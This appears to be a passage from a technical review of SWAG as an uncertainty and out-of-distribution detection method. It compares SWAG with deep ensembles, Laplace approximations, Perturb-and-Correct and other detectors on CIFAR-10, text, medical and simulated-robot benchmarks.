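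The comparison favours snapshot ensembles in one respect. Each cycle lasted 40 epochs, so a hundred cycles took 4,000, far more than SWAG needs. The score of 100 for the Wide ResNet is also suspect, because Ashukha and colleagues think the ordinary networks in that deep ensemble may have needed longer training. Even so, the snapshot ensembles kept improving as they grew, while SWAG levelled off.

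Quint's results suggest that using one basin can weaken OOD detection only modestly. A five-network ensemble's AUROC was about one percentage point higher than SWAG's on near-OOD images, and the gap was smaller on far-OOD images.

### Fitting SWAG in every run

SWAG and deep ensembles cover different parts of the posterior. SWAG describes the spread within one basin, while a deep ensemble has several basins but only one point in each. It seems natural to combine them by training M networks independently and fitting a Gaussian around each:

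p(θ|D) ≈ (1/M) × [N(θ_SWA⁽¹⁾, Σ⁽¹⁾) + … + N(θ_SWA⁽ᴹ⁾, Σ⁽ᴹ⁾)]

MultiSWAG combines several SWAG runs, drawing an equal share of the sampled networks from each run's Gaussian. Maddox and colleagues' ensemble of three SWAG runs was an early example and had a lower NLL than five ordinary networks. Wilson and Izmailov explored the approach further in 2020.

Jordahn and colleagues tested whether combining SWAG with an ensemble still helps as the ensemble grows. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SST-2 (film-review sentences labelled by sentiment) and QM9 (molecules with energies to predict). For each pairing of dataset and architecture, they trained 30 networks from different random starts. They fitted SWAG and two versions of the last-layer Laplace approximation to every network, then formed 30 random ensembles of each size from 2 to 20. Because all the methods started from the same trained networks,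 differences between them could not come from lucky training runs.

For SWAG they drew 200 networks in total, however many runs were in the ensemble. They also replaced batch normalisation in the image networks with an operation that needs no stored statistics, so they did not have to recompute statistics for the sampled networks. The table shows the average NLL on familiar test images.

| Runs in the ensemble | Method | CIFAR-10, small Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10, large Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100, small Wide ResNet |
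|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary | 0.222 | 0.215 | 1.022 |
| 1 | SWA | 0.210 | 0.191 | 1.002 |
| 1 | SWAG | 0.180 | 0.146 | 0.960 |
| 2 | Ordinary | 0.175 | 0.161 | 0.885 |
| 2 | SWA | 0.167 | 0.160 | 0.876 |
| 2 | SWAG | 0.160 | 0.136 | 0.863 |
| 5 | Ordinary | 0.151 | 0.134 | 0.799 |
| 5 | SWA | 0.145 | 0.141 | 0.796 |
| 5 | SWAG | 0.149 | 0.130 | 0.802 |
| 20 | Ordinary | 0.139 | 0.120 | 0.755 |
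| 20 | SWA | 0.134 | 0.130 | 0.754 |
| 20 | SWAG | 0.143 | 0.127 | 0.772 |

SWAG improved greatly on ordinary networks with a single run and less with two. Results were mixed with five runs, and with twenty runs SWAG was worse in all three columns.

The table also allows a comparison at equal training compute. For the small Wide ResNet, one SWAG run took about as many epochs as two ordinary networks, even without counting the search for a learning rate. The two ordinary networks had lower NLL on both datasets, by a large margin on CIFAR-100. For the large Wide ResNet, SWAG needed only 25 extra epochs, and one run easily beat two ordinary networks. Whether SWAG does better than an ensemble for the same compute therefore depends on how much additional SGD it requires.

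For the small Wide ResNet, ensembles of SWA networks had the lowest NLL with five or more runs, and sampling weights around the SWA average made it worse. For the large Wide ResNet, sampling improved on SWA at every ensemble size, but with twenty runs, ensembles of ordinary networks had lower NLL than both.

The other datasets also gave mixed results. On the film reviews, SWAG lowered the NLL from 0.412 to 0.401 for one run but raised it from 0.388 to 0.397 for twenty. With twenty runs on the molecules, SWAG still did slightly better than ordinary networks, but SWA did better than both. Averaged over all the datasets and architectures, SWAG ranked first of the five methods for ensembles of up to five runs, and ordinary networks ranked first for ten and twenty.

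### Why the extra spread can hurt

Part of the explanation may be that an ensemble of well-calibrated models tends to be underconfident, meaning that its confidence is lower than its accuracy. Averaging the models' predictions usually raises accuracy, but it cannot raise confidence above the models' average, because the highest class probability in the averaged prediction is never more than the average of the models' highest class probabilities.

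The results on CIFAR-100 fit this pattern. One SWAG run was 74.4% accurate with a calibration error of 2.0%, so its mean confidence was at most 76.4%. Twenty runs together were 79.4% accurate, so their confidence was roughly 3 points or more too low, and their measured calibration error was 7.9%. Ordinary networks start out overconfident, so averaging corrects them at first. Their calibration error fell from 6.6% for one network to 1.9% for two, then rose to 4.9% for twenty.

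Jordahn and colleagues chose SWAG's learning rate separately for each run, based on how well that run alone predicted validation data. This favours a Gaussian wide enough to correct a single network's overconfidence, which may be too wide for a member of an ensemble. They tested this by multiplying all the covariances by a factor between 0.001 and 1. Narrower Gaussians improved the NLL in almost every case. On CIFAR-10, an intermediate width gave SWAG ensembles a lower NLL than ordinary ones, especially with five or ten runs, but the benefit faded as the ensemble grew. Tuning the members together might therefore improve MultiSWAG.

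Other changes made little difference. The predictions had stopped improving by 200 samples, so the result was not caused by using too few samples. Using validation data to set how much weight each run received produced almost equal weights. The Gaussians may be poor approximations, as may the prior that weight decay implies.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs with larger ensembles

The extra spread affected OOD detection differently. Jordahn and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 networks on street-view house numbers and CIFAR-100, and used other datasets for the remaining tasks. In small ensembles, adding local Gaussians generally improved both the AUROC and the predictions on familiar data. With ten or twenty runs, it still raised the AUROC very slightly but usually made the predictions on familiar data worse. The best way to add the spread varied with the dataset and architecture, so SWAG did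 not consistently beat the Laplace approximation. On the molecules, SWA ensembles detected OOD data better than SWAG ensembles.

This trade-off is plausible because wider Gaussians make the sampled networks' predictions differ more on all inputs. That helps detect unfamiliar inputs, but too much variation makes the predicted probabilities for familiar inputs less accurate.

Storage makes the combination harder to justify. Five SWAG fits of the size Quint measured would need 4,900 MiB, enough for about 115 ordinary networks. Jordahn and colleagues kept 100 deviations per run for the small Wide ResNet, so one of their SWAG fits contained about as many numbers as 102 networks. They recommend ordinary deep ensembles to anyone who can store and run ten or more networks. For those without enough memory, they suggest the last-layer Laplace approximation, which adds far less storage per network than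 SWAG.

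## The 2026 CIFAR-10 comparison in which SWAG led

Quint compared SWAG with four other existing single-model methods and a deep ensemble while testing a new method, Perturb-and-Correct. Each classifier was trained on CIFAR-10 and then scored images from six other datasets. SWAG's lead over the other existing single-model methods is clearer on near-OOD images than on far-OOD ones. The comparison left out several detectors with higher published scores.

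### The test images

The images came from OpenOOD v1.5, which Zhang and colleagues built because papers on OOD detection used so many different datasets that their results were hard to compare. For CIFAR-10 it uses these collections:

| Group | Collection | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Near OOD | CIFAR-100 | Objects and animals from 100 other classes |
| Near OOD | TinyImageNet | Small photographs from 200 ImageNet classes |
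| Far OOD | MNIST | Handwritten digits |
| Far OOD | SVHN | House numbers from street-view images |
| Far OOD | Textures | Close-up patterns and surfaces |
| Far OOD | Places365 | Scenes |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from a larger collection, Tiny Images, so they differ in subject but hardly in style. TinyImageNet and Places365 contain some images that overlap with the CIFAR classes, so the benchmark would wrongly penalise a detector for treating a photograph of a truck, for example, as familiar. Zhang and colleagues therefore removed 1,203 images from TinyImageNet and 1,305 from Places365. They also rejected two popular test sets because resizing had left visible artefacts that made the images trivial to detect.

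The AUROC for each group is the average of the AUROCs for its collections (two for near-OOD, four for far-OOD), with every collection weighted equally regardless of how many images it contains.

### Training and tuning

Quint used a pre-activation ResNet-18, which applies batch normalisation and the ReLU before each convolution instead of after it. Training lasted 300 epochs, with batches of 128 images, momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0005. Quint varied the training images with random flips, crops and blanked-out squares. The learning rate rose to 0.1 over the first five epochs and then fell towards zero along a cosine curve. Quint trained on 45,000 of the 50,000 training images and kept the other 5,000 for validation.

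For each method, Quint chose the settings with the lowest NLL on these validation images after temperature scaling, without using any OOD images. This is realistic, since practitioners rarely know what kinds of unfamiliar images they will encounter, but these settings may not be the best for detection.

Quint tuned only the epoch at which SWAG starts to collect iterates, trying 160 and 240 and choosing 240 based on validation results. Quint fixed the other settings in advance: one iterate per epoch, K = 20 stored deviations and 50 sampled networks, each with new batch-normalisation statistics from 2,048 images.

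This version of SWAG differs from the one in the 2019 experiments. It collects about 60 iterates instead of about 140, and Quint's list of SWAG settings has no separate learning rate. If SWAG followed the same cosine schedule as the other methods, its learning rate at epoch e was

η = 0.05 × (1 + cos(π × (e − 5)/295))

This gives a learning rate of about 0.01 at epoch 240, the constant rate Maddox and colleagues used for two of their three CIFAR networks. But the rate falls to about 0.001 by epoch 280, and the 20 stored deviations come from later epochs. The low-rank part of the Gaussian would therefore describe much smaller weight movements than in 2019.

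### The baselines

The Mahalanobis detector works with the features in the network's last hidden layer. It computes the mean feature vector μₖ of each class and a shared covariance matrix Σ from the training images. The score for a new image with features f is its squared distance from the nearest class mean:

min over k of (f − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μₖ)

The inverse covariance makes a deviation count for more in directions where the training features vary little.

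ReAct with Energy combines two techniques. The Energy score is

E = −ln(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₀))

and a higher value signals an unfamiliar image. It includes information that the softmax discards. Suppose one image has a top logit of 10 and nine logits of 0, while another has a top logit of 5 and nine of −5. The softmax gives both a confidence of 99.96%, but their energies are −10 and −5. ReAct adds a step before the logits, capping unusually large values in the last hidden layer, because unfamiliar images often produce a few extreme ones.

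Last-layer Laplace (LLLA) applies the Laplace approximation only to the weights of the final layer. Quint tried six prior strengths and averaged the predictions of 50 samples.

Epinet attaches a small extra network to the trained classifier. The extra network's input includes the classifier's features and a random vector called an index, which had eight numbers here. Each index gives a different prediction, and the extra network learns during training how much the predictions should vary. Quint trained it for 100 epochs.

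The deep ensemble had five networks and serves as a more expensive reference.

### Perturb-and-Correct

Perturb-and-Correct builds 50 different networks from one trained network. For each copy, it adds a random change to the weights of one hidden layer, then adjusts the next layer so that its output on a sample of training images stays almost the same. Let h(x) be the original input to the next layer, h̃(x) the input after the random change, and W₀ and b₀ the next layer's original weights and constants. The adjustment finds the W and b that minimise

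Σ ‖W h̃(x) + b − (W₀ h(x) + b₀)‖² + λ‖W − W₀‖² + λ‖b − b₀‖²

The sum runs over the sampled training images, and the terms with λ keep the adjustment small. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, so it needs no further training by gradient descent. Each copy uses its own random sample of images, which adds some variety.

A small example shows why the copies can agree on familiar images but not on unfamiliar ones. Suppose a hidden layer has two outputs, h₁ and h₂, which are equal for every training image, and the next layer adds them. In one copy, the random change multiplies h₁ by 1.5. The next layer's weights must satisfy 1.5w₁ + w₂ = 2, and the smallest adjustment from (1, 1) gives (0.77, 0.85). In another copy, the random change halves h₁, and the smallest adjustment gives (1.2, 1.4).

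| Image | Original h₁ and h₂ | Original output | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Unfamiliar | 2 and 0 | 2 | 2.31 | 1.20 |

The correction relies on h₁ and h₂ being equal, as they are in the training data, and stops working on images for which they differ.

Quint analyses this with a quantity called leverage, which measures how poorly the sampled training images cover the features of a new image. If leverage is low and the random change is small, the corrected output must stay close to the original. If leverage is high, the correction doesn't force the copies to agree, though they still might.

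On CIFAR-10, Quint made random changes to the first convolution in one of the network's residual blocks (its repeated units) and corrected the second. The changes used 20 directions in weight space. Quint searched more settings for this method than for SWAG, trying six blocks, three sizes of random change and three sampling fractions, varying one setting at a time.

### Results

The table shows average percentages, ordered by near AUROC. Higher is better for AUROC and lower is better for FPR95.

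| Method | Near AUROC | Far AUROC | Near FPR95 | Far FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturb-and-Correct | 91.55 | 95.09 | 33.08 | 18.15 |
| Deep ensemble of 5 | 91.10 | 94.63 | 40.39 | 19.49 |
| SWAG | 90.03 | 94.19 | 44.71 | 22.09 |
| LLLA | 88.97 | 93.04 | 54.12 | 28.44 |
| ReAct with Energy | 88.63 | 92.50 | 54.39 | 29.78 |
| Epinet | 88.07 | 92.16 | 63.37 | 35.10 |
| Mahalanobis | 87.98 | 93.25 | 66.30 | 38.30 |

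SWAG had the lowest classification accuracy of all the methods, at 95.37%. Perturb-and-Correct reached 95.59% and the deep ensemble 96.56%. Mahalanobis, ReAct with Energy, LLLA and Epinet were between 95.74% and 95.77%, and SWAG made about 40 more mistakes per 10,000 test images than those four. The difference is small, but it means that SWAG's lead in detection did not come from a better classifier.

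Even the best of these detectors would raise many false alarms on near-OOD images. Zhang and colleagues count OOD images as positive. Under that convention, a SWAG detector set to catch 95% of near-OOD images would also flag about 4,471 of every 10,000 familiar images, and Perturb-and-Correct would flag 3,308. Far-OOD images are easier to detect, but SWAG would still flag more than a fifth of familiar images.

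Quint's list of settings includes MC dropout and an ordinary network scored by its maximum probability, but the table has no row for either. Without the ordinary network, the results do not show how much SWAG improves on the simplest detector under the same training recipe.

### How far SWAG's lead holds

Quint calls SWAG the "strongest single-model uncertainty baseline", which is true in all four columns. LLLA came second on FPR95, 9.41 percentage points worse than SWAG on near-OOD images and 6.35 points worse on far-OOD images. The far-OOD gap is less certain, because the standard deviations were 4.91 points for SWAG and 6.72 for LLLA.

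A higher AUROC does not guarantee a better FPR95, because AUROC takes every threshold into account and FPR95 only one. Consider two invented detectors:

- Detector A gives 90% of OOD images a higher score than any familiar image, but scatters the other 10% evenly among the familiar images. Its AUROC is 95%. To catch 95% of OOD images it must catch half of the scattered ones, which means flagging 50% of familiar images.
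- Detector B places each OOD image above at least 80% of the familiar images, with positions spread evenly between 80% and 100%. Its AUROC is only 90%, but it can catch 95% of OOD images while flagging just 19% of familiar ones.

Mahalanobis and LLLA show a milder version of this pattern on far-OOD images. Mahalanobis had a slightly higher AUROC (93.25% against 93.04%), but its FPR95 was almost ten points worse, so someone who needs to catch nearly all far-OOD images might prefer LLLA.

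The baselines do not include Perturb-and-Correct, which also needs only one training run and beat SWAG in every column. SWAG therefore came second among the single-model methods in the table on every measure of detection.

On near-OOD images, SWAG led ReAct with Energy by 1.40 points, Epinet by 1.96 and Mahalanobis by 2.05. SWAG and these three methods each had a standard deviation of at most 0.15 points, so these leads are unlikely to be luck. SWAG also led LLLA by 1.06 points, but LLLA's results varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.69.

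The far-OOD lead is less certain. SWAG was 0.94 points ahead of Mahalanobis, the runner-up, but SWAG's results had a standard deviation of 1.03 over five random seeds. If the runs are independent, Welch's method gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference of roughly −0.3 to 2.2 points, so the data are compatible with no lead or with one about twice as large as observed.

The same variation affects the comparison with the deep ensemble, a reference method that needs more compute. The ensemble was 1.07 points ahead of SWAG on near-OOD images, a clear gap given standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.15. On far-OOD images the gap was 0.44 points, less than half of SWAG's standard deviation.

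### Stronger detectors outside the comparison

Zhang and colleagues published CIFAR-10 results for several detectors that Quint did not test. The table lists those that need one training run, use no OOD images in training and exceed SWAG's 90.03% on near-OOD images or its 94.19% on far-OOD images. It also includes an ordinary network scored by maximum probability.

| Detector | Near AUROC | Far AUROC | Higher than SWAG's result |
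|---|---|---|---|
| RotPred | 92.68 | about 96.5 | Near and far |
| LogitNorm | 92.33 | 96.74 | Near and far |
| CIDER | 90.71 | 94.71 | Near and far |
| KNN | 90.64 | 92.96 | Near only |
| G-ODIN | 89.12 | 95.51 | Far only |
| Maximum probability | 88.03 | 90.73 | Neither |

Four of the five stronger detectors change how the network learns. RotPred trains it to recognise how far an image has been rotated as well as what the image shows. LogitNorm rescales the logits to a fixed length when it computes the training loss, so the network cannot reduce the loss by making all its logits larger. CIDER trains the features of each class to form a tight cluster far from the other clusters. G-ODIN divides each logit by a second learned quantity meant to reflect how familiar the image is.

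KNN (k-nearest neighbours) uses an ordinary trained network and measures the distance from a new image's features to the k-th closest features among the training images. Of the 20 methods that Zhang and colleagues applied to an already trained CIFAR-10 network, only KNN had a higher near AUROC than SWAG, and none had a higher far AUROC. ViM came closest on far AUROC, at 93.48%. It combines the logits with the part of an image's features that falls outside the main directions of variation in the training data.

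Training with OOD images can give still higher scores. Outlier exposure, which teaches the network to be uncertain about a separate set of unrelated images, reached 94.82% on near-OOD images and 96.00% on far-OOD images. This is not a fair comparison with SWAG, which is trained only on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues also found that training with OOD images helps mainly when the OOD test images resemble those used in training.

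These figures are not directly comparable with Quint's, because the networks and training differed.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Quint |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-18 | Pre-activation ResNet-18 |
| Training length | 100 epochs | 300 epochs |
| Training images | 50,000 | 45,000 |
| Accuracy of an ordinary network | 95.06% | about 95.8% |
| Basis for choosing settings | AUROC on ID and OOD validation images | NLL on ID validation images |

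Two detectors appear in both studies and give some idea of how much this matters.

| Detector | Near AUROC, Zhang and colleagues | Near AUROC, Quint | Far AUROC, Zhang and colleagues | Far AUROC, Quint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 84.20 | 87.98 | 89.72 | 93.25 |
| ReAct | 87.11 | 88.63 | 90.42 | 92.50 |

Both scored 1.5 to 3.8 points higher in Quint's study, even though Zhang and colleagues had the advantage of tuning on OOD images. Quint's longer training or different network probably explains most of the improvement. If so, the detectors missing from Quint's comparison would score higher there than in their published results, and SWAG would score lower under the older recipe.

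This could change the ranking. If KNN gained only as much as ReAct did, it would reach about 92.2% near and 95.0% far, ahead of SWAG in both columns and close to Perturb-and-Correct, with only one network to evaluate per image instead of 50. But KNN might not gain as much, since it and ReAct use different information from the network. Longer training could also help the ordinary network more than it helps a method such as LogitNorm, which already corrects one problem with ordinary training.

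LogitNorm and RotPred would be the most likely to stay ahead of SWAG if all the methods used the same recipe, because their published scores are more than two points higher on both near and far out-of-distribution data. CIDER leads by only 0.68 points on near data and 0.52 on far data, which is less than the differences between the two studies.

A high rank on CIFAR-10 is also weak evidence of how well a method will do on larger datasets. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their tests on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, LogitNorm had a near AUROC of 74.62% and KNN had 71.10%. Both were below the 76.02% obtained using an ordinary network's maximum probability.

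## Whether other tests agree

Results from other CIFAR-10 tests vary on how well SWAG detects unfamiliar images. In a comparison from 2020, its AUROC was up to nine percentage points higher than an ordinary network's, but in one from 2021 it was slightly lower. Deep ensembles had higher AUROCs than SWAG in all three CIFAR-10 comparisons that report both. SWAG did much worse on a different kind of problem, predicting the motion of simulated robots.

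### The 2019 test with five classes

Maddox and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on five of the CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on images from all ten. The images from the other five classes are near OOD. They used predictive entropy as the uncertainty score.

Instead of an AUROC, they sorted the entropies of familiar and unfamiliar images into bins and measured how much the two histograms differed, using KL divergence in both directions:

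separation = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) + Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of familiar images in bin i, and qᵢ is the share of unfamiliar images. A higher value means the histograms overlap less.

| Method | Separation |
|---|---|
| SWAG | 3.31 |
| Ordinary SGD | 3.14 |
| MC dropout | 3.04 |
| Ordinary SGD with temperature scaling | 2.98 |
| SWAG-Diagonal | 2.27 |
| SWA | 1.68 |

SWAG had the highest separation, but only 5% higher than the ordinary network's. The paper's text describes SWAG and dropout as the best methods, although the ordinary network came second. An appendix also describes the histograms for SWAG-Diagonal as more distinct than those for the other methods except SWAG, but three of those methods had a higher separation than SWAG-Diagonal. The clearest difference is between SWA and SWAG. Averaging the weights, as SWA does, cut the separation almost in half, and sampling around the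 average, as SWAG does, restored it.

This measure is a weak guide to detection because it doesn't show whether the familiar or unfamiliar images have higher entropy, and it depends heavily on bins that are almost empty. An empty bin would make the formula infinite, so Maddox and colleagues smoothed the bins by 10⁻⁷. If this means adding 10⁻⁷ to each share, a bin with 1% of the familiar images and no unfamiliar ones contributes 0.12 to the total. With one unfamiliar image out of 5,000, the same bin contributes 0.04, so a single image can change the separation by 0.08, almost half of SWAG's lead over the ordinary network.

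### A large gain in 2020

Mitros and colleagues used a Wide ResNet-28-10 to compare SWAG with three other methods and an ordinary network. One of the methods was a prior network, which predicts a distribution over class probabilities and learns from a second dataset to be uncertain about OOD images. Another was a joint energy model, which trains the classifier to model the images as well as their labels. The table shows the results for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with the AUROC of predictive entropy in the last three columns.

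| Method | Accuracy | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 95.06% | 86.27% | 89.72% | 88.83% |
| MC dropout | 96.22% | 89.92% | 96.25% | 92.04% |
| Prior network | 88.10% | 85.60% | 98.90% | 83.30% |
| Joint energy model | 92.83% | 87.35% | 89.22% | 89.84% |
| SWAG | 96.53% | 91.89% | 98.62% | 95.12% |

SWAG did best on CIFAR-100 and bedrooms, and nearly matched the prior network on house numbers. The prior network did poorly on CIFAR-100 even though CIFAR-100 was its second training dataset. Mitros and colleagues attribute this to overlap between some of the classes in the two training datasets.

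They also trained networks on three other datasets, which gave twelve pairings of familiar and unfamiliar images. SWAG beat the ordinary network in eleven of them. The average gain in AUROC over the ordinary network was 6.6% for SWAG, 6.5% for prior networks and 2.8% for MC dropout. They judged SWAG the most effective method overall because it classified familiar images accurately and needed no unfamiliar images for training. They recommended prior networks for someone who cares only about detection.

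The comparison probably overstates what SWAG adds to a well-trained network. The ordinary network was 95.06% accurate, whereas Izmailov and colleagues had reached 96.18% with the same architecture and ordinary SGD. A more accurate ordinary network might also have detected unfamiliar images better. The table has no result for SWA, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from sampling.

SWAG also lost much of its advantage when the training changed. Mitros and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with defences against adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to fool a classifier. One defence, Top-k, passes on only the strongest signals in a layer. With Top-k, SWAG's AUROC on CIFAR-100 fell to 84.7%, while the ordinary network reached 90.6%. SWAG still did better than the ordinary network on images of house numbers but worse on images of bedrooms. SWAG's accuracy also dropped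 to 91.7%, against 94.5% for the ordinary network, so its settings may not have suited the altered network.

With no defence, SWAG's entropy had an AUROC of 73.8% on the adversarial images. MC dropout had 36.5% and the ordinary network 13.7%, so both were usually more certain about altered images than about clean ones. SWAG still classified only 0.55% of the altered images correctly.

### SWAG-Diagonal with borrowed settings

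URSABench (Vadera and colleagues, also 2020) reports less favourable results. It tested SWAG-Diagonal, which omits covariances between weights, on ResNet-50 and Wide ResNet-28-10. Each run started from a trained network and fitted the Gaussian to the last 20 iterates. Vadera and colleagues took the Wide ResNet settings from earlier work and reused them for ResNet-50, changing only the weight decay.

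Two of the competing methods also build on SGD. Subspace inference uses the SGD path to choose 20 directions in weight space, then samples weights from the space they span according to the loss. Cyclical SGLD adds random noise to SGD so that its iterates approximate draws from the posterior, and repeatedly raises the learning rate to explore more of the weight space. The table gives the AUROC on images of house numbers for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

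| Method | ResNet-50, entropy | ResNet-50, mutual information | Wide ResNet, entropy | Wide ResNet, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 89.2% | – | 96.3% | – |
| SWAG-Diagonal | 90.8% | 87.8% | 94.3% | 91.4% |
| MC dropout | 93.8% | 92.6% | 92.2% | 89.7% |
| Subspace inference | 94.7% | 94.9% | 97.0% | 89.7% |
| Cyclical SGLD | 96.8% | 96.6% | 97.4% | 96.8% |

When scored by entropy, SWAG-Diagonal did slightly better than the ordinary ResNet-50 but worse than the ordinary Wide ResNet. Subspace inference did better than both ordinary networks, so the SGD path was useful when the sampler also used the loss.

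The settings seem to have suited SWAG-Diagonal poorly. With the Wide ResNet, its accuracy was 91.9%, compared with 96.3% for the ordinary network, and its NLL was 0.260. Maddox and colleagues obtained an NLL of 0.108 with the same method and architecture. The ordinary networks' NLLs were much closer across the two studies, at 0.138 and 0.129. The URSABench results are therefore weak evidence about well-tuned SWAG, but they show that it can perform poorly with settings copied from elsewhere.

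Vadera and colleagues also treated STL-10 as out-of-distribution. Every method had an AUROC between 64% and 70% on it when entropy was the detection score. A low AUROC on STL-10 is not necessarily a failure, because the dataset shares most of its classes with CIFAR-10.

### A careful search and a small loss in 2021

In *Laplace Redux*, Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) argue that the Laplace approximation deserves wider use, and compare it with SWAG. They trained a Wide ResNet-16-4, which is smaller than the network in the 2019 and 2020 tests, for 100 epochs. They then ran SGD at a constant learning rate for 40 more epochs, recorded the weights after each epoch, and drew 30 networks with new batch-normalisation statistics.

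Unlike Vadera and colleagues, they searched for a learning rate. They tried five values between 0.001 and 0.1, then five more between 0.001 and 0.005, and chose 0.002. Their rule for choosing the rate included a threshold on the network's average confidence.

The table shows the AUROC on three collections, and the average confidence on the same unfamiliar images. Lower confidence is better on these images.

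| Method | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | LSUN scenes | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 90.1% | 91.8% | 94.5% | 76.1% |
| SWAG | 88.2% | 91.6% | 94.0% | 68.1% |
| Last-layer Laplace | 90.1% | 92.0% | 94.6% | 69.0% |
| Cyclical SGHMC | 87.9% | 91.2% | 92.6% | 69.4% |
| Variational inference | 84.9% | 88.5% | 91.9% | 58.8% |
| Deep ensemble of 5 | 91.4% | 95.4% | 95.3% | 65.4% |

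(Cyclical SGHMC is a relative of cyclical SGLD that uses momentum.)

SWAG did worse than the ordinary network on all three collections. The gaps on house numbers and LSUN were smaller than the variation between runs, but the 1.9-point gap on CIFAR-100 was not. SWAG also did 1.9 points worse than last-layer Laplace on CIFAR-100. But in Quint's comparison, SWAG did about one point better than last-layer Laplace on near-OOD images.

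As with the language-model adapters, more uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs did not mean better detection. SWAG lowered the average confidence on unfamiliar images by 8 points, but its AUROC fell. Variational inference had both the lowest confidence on unfamiliar images and the lowest AUROC of all the methods in the table.

*Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024) describes the same problem in other Bayesian methods. The paper compares them with IVON, a newer variational method, by training on CIFAR-10 and using images of house numbers and flowers as OOD data. The other methods made less confident predictions on unfamiliar images, but their predictions on familiar images were not highly confident either. IVON's predictions were highly confident on familiar images and less confident on unfamiliar ones, and it separated the two groups most clearly.

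### CIFAR-10 results from 2025 and 2026

A more recent test agrees better with Quint's. *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) compares a new version of the Laplace approximation with other methods on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. SWAG had an OOD AUROC of 94.8%, just below the deep ensemble's 95.0% and about 1.2% higher than the new method's. On familiar images, SWAG was less accurate than the ensemble (93.7% compared with 95.2%) and had a higher calibration error than the new method (2.3% compared with 0.6%).

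The conference version of Quint's paper adds a comparison with SCOD, which narrows SWAG's lead. SCOD needs only one trained network and scores an image by how strongly the network's prediction responds to changes in the weights that the training data hardly constrain. It had a lower AUROC than SWAG on both near and far OOD, but a better FPR95.

| Method | Near AUROC | Far AUROC | Near FPR95 | Far FPR95 |
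|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | 90.03% | 94.19% | 44.71% | 22.09% |
| SCOD | 89.69% | 92.56% | 39.40% | 21.41% |

Among the existing single-model methods, SWAG therefore leads on AUROC but not on FPR95. The averages in this version come from three trained networks, so SWAG's lead over Mahalanobis on far-OOD images is less certain than it would be with five. The 95% interval for that lead is roughly −2 to 4 points.

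*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026) also tests both methods. Its OOD data for CIFAR-10 include images of house numbers, CIFAR-100 and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. SWAG beat the other methods on some corruptions, but its results were "extremely dependent on the choice of hyperparameters". SCOD performed well in some settings but needed too much memory for ImageNet.

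### Simulated robots and other data

Quint's paper also contains some of SWAG's worst results. Networks were trained to predict how a simulated robot's state changes after an action, in 11 environments from the physics simulator MuJoCo. Each had four hidden layers of 200 units and predicted a mean and a variance for every output. The familiar data came from robots controlled by an expert policy, and the far-OOD data from robots taking random actions. The OOD score was the average predicted variance, including any disagreement between sampled networks.

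The table ranks six methods by their AUROC on far out-of-distribution data over ten random seeds. The last column averages the AUROCs that Quint lists for the 11 environments.

| Method | Mean rank | Environments won | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturb-and-Correct | 1.27 | 9 | 97.2% |
| Deep ensemble of 5 | 2.64 | 1 | 82.2% |
| MC dropout | 3.18 | 1 | 79.3% |
| Laplace approximation | 4.18 | 0 | 76.5% |
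| SWAG | 4.64 | 0 | 65.0% |
| Subspace inference | 5.09 | 0 | 62.6% |

SWAG did not get the best score in any environment and ranked above only subspace inference, the other method that relies on the SGD path. It scored 96.4% on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, but did worse than guessing in four environments. In one of these, Humanoid, none of the existing methods exceeded 30%. SWAG's 39.8% on a double pendulum is more informative, because the deep ensemble, MC dropout and the Laplace approximation all scored above 95% there.

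SWAG's uncertainty was also a poor guide to which predictions were wrong. In three environments, its uncertainty on the far-OOD data was negatively correlated with the size of its errors. On familiar data, SWAG had the worst average rank for prediction error.

Quint tuned the width of SWAG's Gaussian separately for each environment, choosing from five scales between 0.1 and 10 by the NLL on familiar validation data. The smallest scale gave the best NLL in five of the 11 environments, and an even smaller one might have done better. Samples close to the average are the safest choice for familiar data, but their predictions also differ less on unfamiliar data. SWAG's narrow intervals in Staber and Da Veiga's regression tests suggest a similar weakness.

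SWAG has also done poorly on medical records and text. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* trained models on hospital records and used newborn patients as the OOD data. SWAG's mutual information had an AUROC of 63.4%, compared with 80.2% for the paper's low-rank Bayesian network, even though SWAG made better predictions for in-distribution patients. SWAG was also worse than the low-rank network at telling news articles from film reviews. Both tests used mutual information, which measures only model disagreement and has often been a weaker signal than predictive entropy. But SWAG also did poorly with predictive entropy in the language-model adapter tests described earlier.

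### The CIFAR-10 results side by side

The table lists the AUROCs from the CIFAR-10 tests, rounded to one decimal place. It leaves out the 2019 test, which used a different measure. Quint's figures are averages over several collections.

| Test | Network | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary network | SWAG | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitros and colleagues | Wide ResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.3% | 91.9% | – |
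| | | House numbers | 89.7% | 98.6% | – |
| | | Bedrooms | 88.8% | 95.1% | – |
| Vadera and colleagues (SWAG-Diagonal) | ResNet-50 | House numbers | 89.2% | 90.8% | – |
| | Wide ResNet-28-10 | House numbers | 96.3% | 94.3% | – |
| Daxberger and colleagues | Wide ResNet-16-4 | CIFAR-100 | 90.1% | 88.2% | 91.4% |
| | | House numbers | 91.8% | 91.6% | 95.4% |
| | | LSUN scenes | 94.5% | 94.0% | 95.3% |
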